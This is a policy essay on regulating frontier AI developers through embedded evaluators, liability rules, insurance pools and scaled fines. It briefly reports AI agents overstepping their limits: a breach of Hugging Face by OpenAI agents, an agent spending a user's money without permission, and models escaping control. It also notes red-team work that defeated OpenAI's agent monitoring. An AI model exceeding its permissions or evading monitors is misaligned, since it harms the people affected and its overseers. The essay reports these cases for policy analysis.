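In the model, a government that did all the regulating itself would deter more unsafe conduct than private regulators with the same detection rate. It would also slow companies down when the risk was worth taking, but Bova and colleagues found that this drawback stops mattering once AI could do enough harm to people outside the industry. The main argument for private regulators in the model is therefore weakest for the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

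### Evaluators and inspectors inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can spend several months watching how a company makes decisions, while an ordinary auditor sees only what the company has prepared for the visit.

Some work of this kind has appeared since. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It did not say that any of this fulfilled the September promises. A METR employee had already spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in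 a project published in March, so the autumn work could just continue what the companies were doing before.

Voluntary access also gives the public an uneven view of the industry. Between January and early November 2026, METR listed eight reviews or tests that each covered a single company's models or systems. Six covered Anthropic, two covered OpenAI, and none covered Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. A company that keeps evaluators out gets no bad reports from them, so legislators shouldn't treat a company's published problems as evidence that it is more dangerous than a company with none.

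Money is part of the problem. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a non-profit but only about half a day of OpenAI's revenue. More money would let it hire more people, but it would still need the companies' permission to assess them. According to a reader's comment on METR's risk report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process at any time without the public knowing. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

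Legislators could make embedded evaluators much more useful by giving them a legal right to stay at the company. The evaluators would also need to be free to tell the agency directly when the company refuses a request. The company could ask for secrets to be removed from the published report, but the agency would see the full version.

Government inspectors already have such rights in other industries. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. They don't need the plant's business, and its owner can't dismiss them. An AI agency would find it harder to recruit inspectors, because the developers pay far more. It would also depend on political support. Mehta notes that in 2025 the government refocused the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on standards and innovation, and that the centre can't require companies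 to report incidents.

The table lists the most likely way for each arrangement to fail, and evidence that would reveal it.

| Arrangement | Likely failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors hired by the developer | They go easy on the developer to keep the contract | Nothing but clean reports; a developer replaces its auditor after a critical one |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers choose the most lenient, and the government dares not close it | Developers gather at one regulator; regulators miss planted flaws but keep their licences |
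| Regulators that must repay the government if they miss something | The government never looks for what they missed | Years pass without a repayment |
| Embedded evaluators | The company restricts their access, or they come to think like its staff | Many refused requests; an unexplained departure; evaluators take jobs at the company |
| Government inspectors | The agency has too few experts or loses political support | Unfilled posts; inspectors copy the developer's own test results; inspections fall after an election |

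In an industry with few developers, a run of clean reports takes longer to become suspicious. Suppose honest auditors find a serious problem in 30% of audits. Five developers audited once a year would then all get clean reports in about 17% of years. The chance of 15 clean reports in a row over three years is only 0.5%, but by then the developers may have released several generations of models. Repeated tests and planted flaws would reveal a bad auditor sooner. Both of METR's three-week tests of monitoring systems found new weaknesses, so auditors who examine a similar system and find none should have to explain how they searched.

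### Rules that companies learn to game

Even an honest auditor can only check what the rules require. China has a precise standard for companies that offer AI services to the public. As Hadfield and Clark describe it, a company must have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone can check these numbers, but a developer could train its model to respond correctly to questions like those in the test while leaving it unsafe elsewhere.

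*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates what happens when rules become precise enough for software to check. Each simulated market had 80 companies that could choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The companies learned from their profits and copied successful competitors. The table gives the average results over 30 runs for four kinds of regulation, with harm measured on the simulation's own scale.

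| Regulation | Companies just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rules that never change | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rules that never change | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules with regular updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules with updates, random audits and checks on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Precise rules showed companies where the limit was, and more of them moved close to it. Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but did not reliably stop this, because companies found the new limit. The last design, which included a check for actual harm and a random element, worked better without a larger audit budget. Most of the improvement came from the harm check. In a smaller set of runs by He, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. Without either feature, harm was 0.196 even with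 a third more audits.

The last design only brought harm back to about the level under vague rules. That doesn't show vague rules are better in practice, because the simulation leaves out courts, lobbying and legal advice, and it uses assumed costs and harms for each strategy, not ones measured in a real industry. Five large developers may also behave differently from the simulation's 80 companies, which copy one another, because they have enough lawyers and engineers to find the limit of the rules on their own.

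The simulation is more believable because the false readings in Gujarat also clustered just inside the limit. But the auditors in Gujarat were falsifying the figures, whereas many of the simulated companies really were just inside the limit. Repeating the measurements would expose falsified figures, but it would not reveal the problem with companies whose true figures are just inside the limit.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and making the rules more specific as regulators learn what works. They say specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but also become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Their approach depends on close supervision by regulators and outside experts, so they also want governments to build expertise urgently. Without it, a developer could interpret a broad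 principle however it liked, because regulators would not know enough to challenge it.

An agency can combine the two approaches by publishing the standard but not the exact tests. Developers would know, for example, that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, but not which 500 questions the auditor would ask this year. He recommends using chance only to decide what to inspect, and never keeping the law secret. Evidence of harm should normally lead to a closer investigation or the loss of a safe harbour, not to automatic liability. The company should be given the reasons and be able to challenge them.

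## Designing liability and penalties that large developers cannot discount

A large developer can discount a legal threat if it lacks the money to pay, if it is shielded from liability, or if it doubts that anyone will carry out the punishment. Higher fines alone solve none of these problems.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Suppose the law required the developer, which has $20 billion to lose, to insure against the full $100 billion accident. At a 1% yearly chance of an accident, the premium would be about $1 billion a year before the insurer's own costs. If the insurer can check for the $300 million safety measure and halves the premium for it, the developer saves $500 million by spending $300 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the developer skips the measure. A law that requires insurance should therefore also give insurers the right to inspect.

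Nobody sells a $100 billion policy for AI accidents, and some insurers are withdrawing from much smaller risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse claims under a business's general liability policy when a chatbot or similar tool caused the harm. Other insurers sell separate cover for specific failures. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured companies against AI products that perform worse than promised.

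Developers seem to have little insurance of their own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of the $100 billion accident.

A minimum capital rule would make developers keep enough money to pay damages. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer took the $300 million precaution only if it had at least $60 billion to lose. But if keeping that much in safe assets cost the developer 3% a year in lost returns, the rule would cost it $1.8 billion a year. A regulator that knew about the precaution could require it directly. The rule would also exclude every developer without $60 billion, which the largest companies might welcome. A cheaper reform is to make parent companies liable for their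 AI subsidiaries, so that a rich company can't avoid paying damages by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with almost no assets.

### What nuclear power's insurance pool can teach

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Act's compulsory insurance scheme pays victims in layers. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers and technology experts discussed similar compulsory insurance for AI at a congressional event in October 2026.

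| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay the second layer in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so one accident is less likely to bankrupt the other owners. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

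In return for the limit, reactor owners must join the pool and may have to pay for a competitor's accident. Since 1966, they have also had to give up most of their legal defences if the government declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims of such an accident don't have to prove negligence. This concession is worth less than it sounds, because the regulator decided that even the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial plant, did not qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, all from the first layer.

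The limit is also a subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure against harm above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate was only $600,000. For 95 reactors, the total would be between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year, depending on the estimate and without adjusting for inflation. The subsidy is hard to estimate mainly because there have been too few severe accidents to know how likely one is, and the same problem would be worse for AI.

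An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five developers would each have to promise $20 billion to cover a $100 billion accident, while nuclear operators promise less than $200 million per reactor. An AI accident could also scare investors away from every developer at once, just when the developers had to pay into the pool. And victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas a nuclear accident happens at a known plant.

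Equal contributions would weaken deterrence as well. Suppose five rich developers share the cost of any accident equally. A developer that halves its own 1% risk for $300 million lowers its expected contribution by only $100 million a year, so it skips a measure it would have adopted if it paid for the whole accident. As a result, the other four developers' expected contributions are each $100 million a year higher.

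The developer that caused the accident should therefore pay first, up to everything it has, and the pool should cover only the shortfall. If the developer with $20 billion caused the accident, the other four would owe $20 billion each. At a 1% yearly risk, each would expect to pay $200 million a year for this competitor's accidents, so they would have a strong reason to ask for strict audits of it. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry similarly founded an institute to inspect its members' plants. The government would still need to decide who could join an AI pool, because established developers could otherwise use membership to keep out newcomers.

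### What a developer should prove to earn a shield

Ball proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not over harm the company or its models caused without such misuse. For example, Ball thinks a developer should be liable if its model escaped during a test and defrauded people. His proposal would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, which involved no customer.

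He mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. When a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any crime could seem foreseeable to a company selling it. He also doubts that lawsuits compensate people efficiently. In American injury cases, victims get only about half of what defendants pay, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% to victims.

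The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, for the reason Anthropic gave about laptops in 2024. A developer can often train its model to refuse an attack. Ball himself notes that these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The figures on compensation are more persuasive, but they support an efficient compensation fund at least as much as a liability shield.

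Critics of certification worry that it would let developers buy immunity. In the earlier example, a full liability shield was worth $300 million a year more to a rich developer if the auditor did not require the safety measure. A lenient certifier could therefore charge far more than a strict one and still attract clients. Ball's plan has safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers, but both the certifier and its client would have reason to hide any leniency from officials.

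Some proposed shields ask for much less. The shield Senator Lummis proposed for cases of professional error would require developers to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications, according to PYMNTS. A doctor might use this information to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, so the condition makes some sense there. It would make little sense for a cyberattack, because publishing a model's weaknesses does nothing to fix them. Before a developer gets a shield against claims for catastrophic harm, it should have to prove in court that:

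- an auditor it did not choose tested its safeguards, and it adopted every precaution the auditor found to cost less than the harm it would prevent;
- it kept those safeguards working after release;
- it hid nothing relevant from the auditor;
- victims can still get compensation from an insurer or a pool.

The developer should have to prove these points because it has the records. The shield could also limit damages rather than abolish them. If the law capped a rich developer's strict liability at $60 billion, the $300 million measure would still break even.

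Another approach is to let compliance count as evidence without settling the case. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would treat an AI product that breaks a safety law as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. A court could consider compliance in the developer's favour but still find the product defective. Passing an easy audit would then protect the developer much less than it would under a full shield.

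### Negligence or strict liability

Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But lawyers warn in Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. Some victims are testing the question already. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman sued over sexualised images that a chatbot made of her, and she claimed both negligence and strict liability for a defective product. She sued only the developer and not the users who requested the images, as Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*

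The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Each developer that contributed to a model would be liable for the whole loss, and the developers could then split the bill according to how much of the harm each had caused. Suppose a small company adapted a large developer's model, the adapted model caused $10 billion of harm, and a court held the small company 70% responsible. If the small company had only $1 billion, victims could collect the other $9 billion from the large developer. Large developers would therefore have good reason to be careful about who adapted their models.

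The bill exempts cloud companies, universities and businesses that merely use a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that these businesses have little ability to test or safeguard models, yet developers use contracts to make them pay. The exemption is reasonable for a shop using a chatbot, but it would also benefit Amazon and Microsoft, which have much more money and technical knowledge. The institute also offers legislators a milder bill that would apply ordinary product liability to frontier models.

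Strict liability encourages precautions that regulators don't know about and discourages the riskiest releases. It can also make cases simpler. In a negligence case over the Hugging Face breach, a court would have to examine how well OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would mainly have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses.

A negligence rule can be a better deterrent than strict liability for some developers that couldn't pay for all the harm from an accident, and it is fairer to careful developers whose safeguards a criminal defeats. Strict liability would be hardest on open-weight developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That limits their exposure, but people harmed after the five years would not have this remedy.

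Ball objects to negligence liability because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order accidents reached court. He also thinks almost any liability rule would in practice become strict liability for open-weight models, since a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. His argument is a good reason for legislators or regulators to define minimum precautions before an accident, but a weaker reason to prevent victims from suing a developer that ignored them.

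Legislators could use both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability fits harm that a model causes when it escapes control or acts in a way nobody requested, because the developer has the most influence over that risk and no criminal shares the blame. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) gives a small example in which an OpenAI agent reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Negligence fits deliberate misuse better, especially if courts presume carelessness when the developer has skipped a required precaution. Cases in which a user gave a vague or reckless instruction would still be hard, so legislators should specify who must prove what the user asked for.

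### American proposals to widen liability

Blackburn's proposal was still a discussion draft in March 2026, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). It incorporates the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin announced that bill in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

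The draft's text, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn as *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would let victims win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care". Victims would still have to prove the defect, which makes this rule milder than the Future of Life Institute's.

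Under the draft, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system could also have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This would give businesses a reason to avoid suppliers with no assets, but a small shop could face a ruinous bill for a fault it had no way of finding. Exempting businesses below a certain size would reduce that danger.

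Developers can also use contracts to avoid paying. One major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A rich customer can ask for a lower price in return, but a small one may be unable to pay its victims. Blackburn's draft would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in developers' contracts with businesses and in consumers' terms of use.

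The draft would let the Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue, but it doesn't list companies. If an AI agent shut down a hospital chain, injured patients could sue under this law, but the company that owns the hospitals would apparently have to rely on state law. The section on developers' duties has "harm to business or consumer" in its title, so the omission may be a drafting mistake.

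Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of a narrower bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help people who never used the product or signed a contract with its maker. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing further liability legislation after winning both houses.

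Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also proposed criminal liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would expose a developer to prosecution and lawsuits if it failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack computers (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer, so the threat could work even at a company too poor to pay damages. The threat could also deter careful engineers from useful security research unless the law clearly defines reasonable safeguards.

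### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect through each member state's law, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if nobody can show it was careless. Damages have no upper limit, and a contract can't remove the victim's rights.

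The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be true. For product claims, these rules restore some of what Europe lost when the Commission dropped its AI Liability Directive.

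The directive leaves much of the risk uncovered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property and data that they don't use solely for work. After the hospital attack, patients might have a claim, but the hospital company would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Unless a member state has decided otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Frontier developers often don't understand why their models behave as they do, so this defence could make the rule work more like negligence in the cases that matter most.

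### Fines that grow with the company

California's S.B. 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. Daily fines are stronger. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or stop a system. But suppose the system brings in half of the same developer's revenue, about $68 million a day, and half of that is profit. By defying the order, the developer would make $34 million a day before paying the $20 million fine.

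Basing a fine on turnover does not necessarily make it tougher. A fine of 5% of daily turnover would cost this developer less than $7 million a day. The law should set the daily fine above what the company gains from the violation, for example by taking all revenue from the model until the company complies. It should also set a fixed minimum for models that earn nothing, which matters most for those that developers use only for their own research.

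Cash fines may still be too small for a company that has a high market value but has already promised much of its income to suppliers. In 1981, law professor John Coffee suggested that such companies could pay in new shares. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay about $15 billion by issuing new shares equal to 1% of its stock. Shareholders would bear the cost, and hospitals and other customers would keep the service. The government should give the shares to a victims' fund or sell them quickly, because otherwise it would profit from the success of a company it regulates.

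### When a threat to stop a model is believable

Officials may hesitate to stop a model that hospitals, banks and government departments use every day. Suppose a developer skips tests on such a model, adding $500 million a year to the expected harm. Stopping the model for a month would avoid about $42 million of that harm but cost customers $2 billion. Officials who considered only that month would leave the model running, and a developer that expected this would not fear the threat of a shutdown. Officials might stop the model anyway to discourage later violations, but with so few developers, they would have few opportunities to show that they would carry out the threat.

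The American government has shown that it will sometimes act. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the suspension is weaker evidence of how it would treat a developer that the armed forces relied on. If officials carry out shutdown threats only against companies they dislike, other companies also have little reason to be careful.

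Four months later, Anthropic circulated a federal bill that would narrow this power. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that there was a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend models. Judicial review is a sensible protection against political abuse, but Anthropic had recently suffered a suspension and had an obvious interest in making another one harder. A better compromise would let officials suspend a model for a few days and then require them to persuade a judge.

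A threat to restrict a developer is more credible than a threat to shut it down completely. Regulators could forbid the developer from accepting new customers, stop it from releasing its next model, or make it return customers to an older version. Lieu's bill allows a slowdown as well as a shutdown. Governments can also keep a second supplier ready for essential services, so that stopping the first is less disruptive.

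Officials' threat to block a model is most credible before anyone depends on it. Senator Blackburn's draft bill would prohibit the release of an advanced system until its developer had complied with a federal testing programme, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Such a ban would not help with dangers that appear after release, and long delays in testing would hold back safe models too.

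### Enforcement so far in Europe and California

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them. In autumn 2026, Axios reported that the EU had begun enforcing the AI Act, but it named no case or fine. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission can't yet enforce the Act's duties against every model in use. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on the most capable models.

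California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, and only the state attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The following month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project could not bring the case itself, so a court will rule on the accusation only if the attorney general sues.

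Outsiders will find it hard to judge California's enforcement until 2027, when state offices must start publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports. A lack of published penalties in the first year could mean that developers complied, that officials were still investigating, or that nobody checked.

Officials have also turned to older laws. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, which Axios took as a sign of possible action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The White House's new AI task force warned in October that it would not tolerate late incident reports, but it specified no punishment. The attorneys general's request is the more serious threat because they can already sue.

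### A checklist for finding partial enforcement

One exemption can defeat an otherwise strict bill. Lieu's bill has fines of up to $20 million a day, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the fines might not have applied. A regulator can also have too little money to enforce the law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave its regulator $300 million over three years, according to an earlier Broadband Breakfast report. That averages $100 million a year, which is less than a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in each day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, emphasises the draft's audits, civil penalties and injunctions, but officials would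 have needed staff to use any of them.

An adviser can put the following questions to any draft.

| Question | Signs of partial enforcement | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue? | Only one official can act; companies or bystanders who suffer harm have no claim | Several public authorities that can sue, and a right for victims to claim damages |
| Who inspects? | The developer chooses the inspector or decides what the inspector sees | Assigned auditors with access to records, staff and unreleased models |
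| With what budget? | The law creates duties but no posts, or the money runs out before the duties do | A fee on developers that pays for a stated number of inspectors |
| What is exempt? | Internal use, testing accidents or older models fall outside the rules | A test against recent incidents: would the law have covered each one? |
| How fast do penalties rise? | A fixed maximum per violation, or a daily fine below the daily profit | Daily fines above the gain from the violation, with higher fines for repeated or hidden violations |
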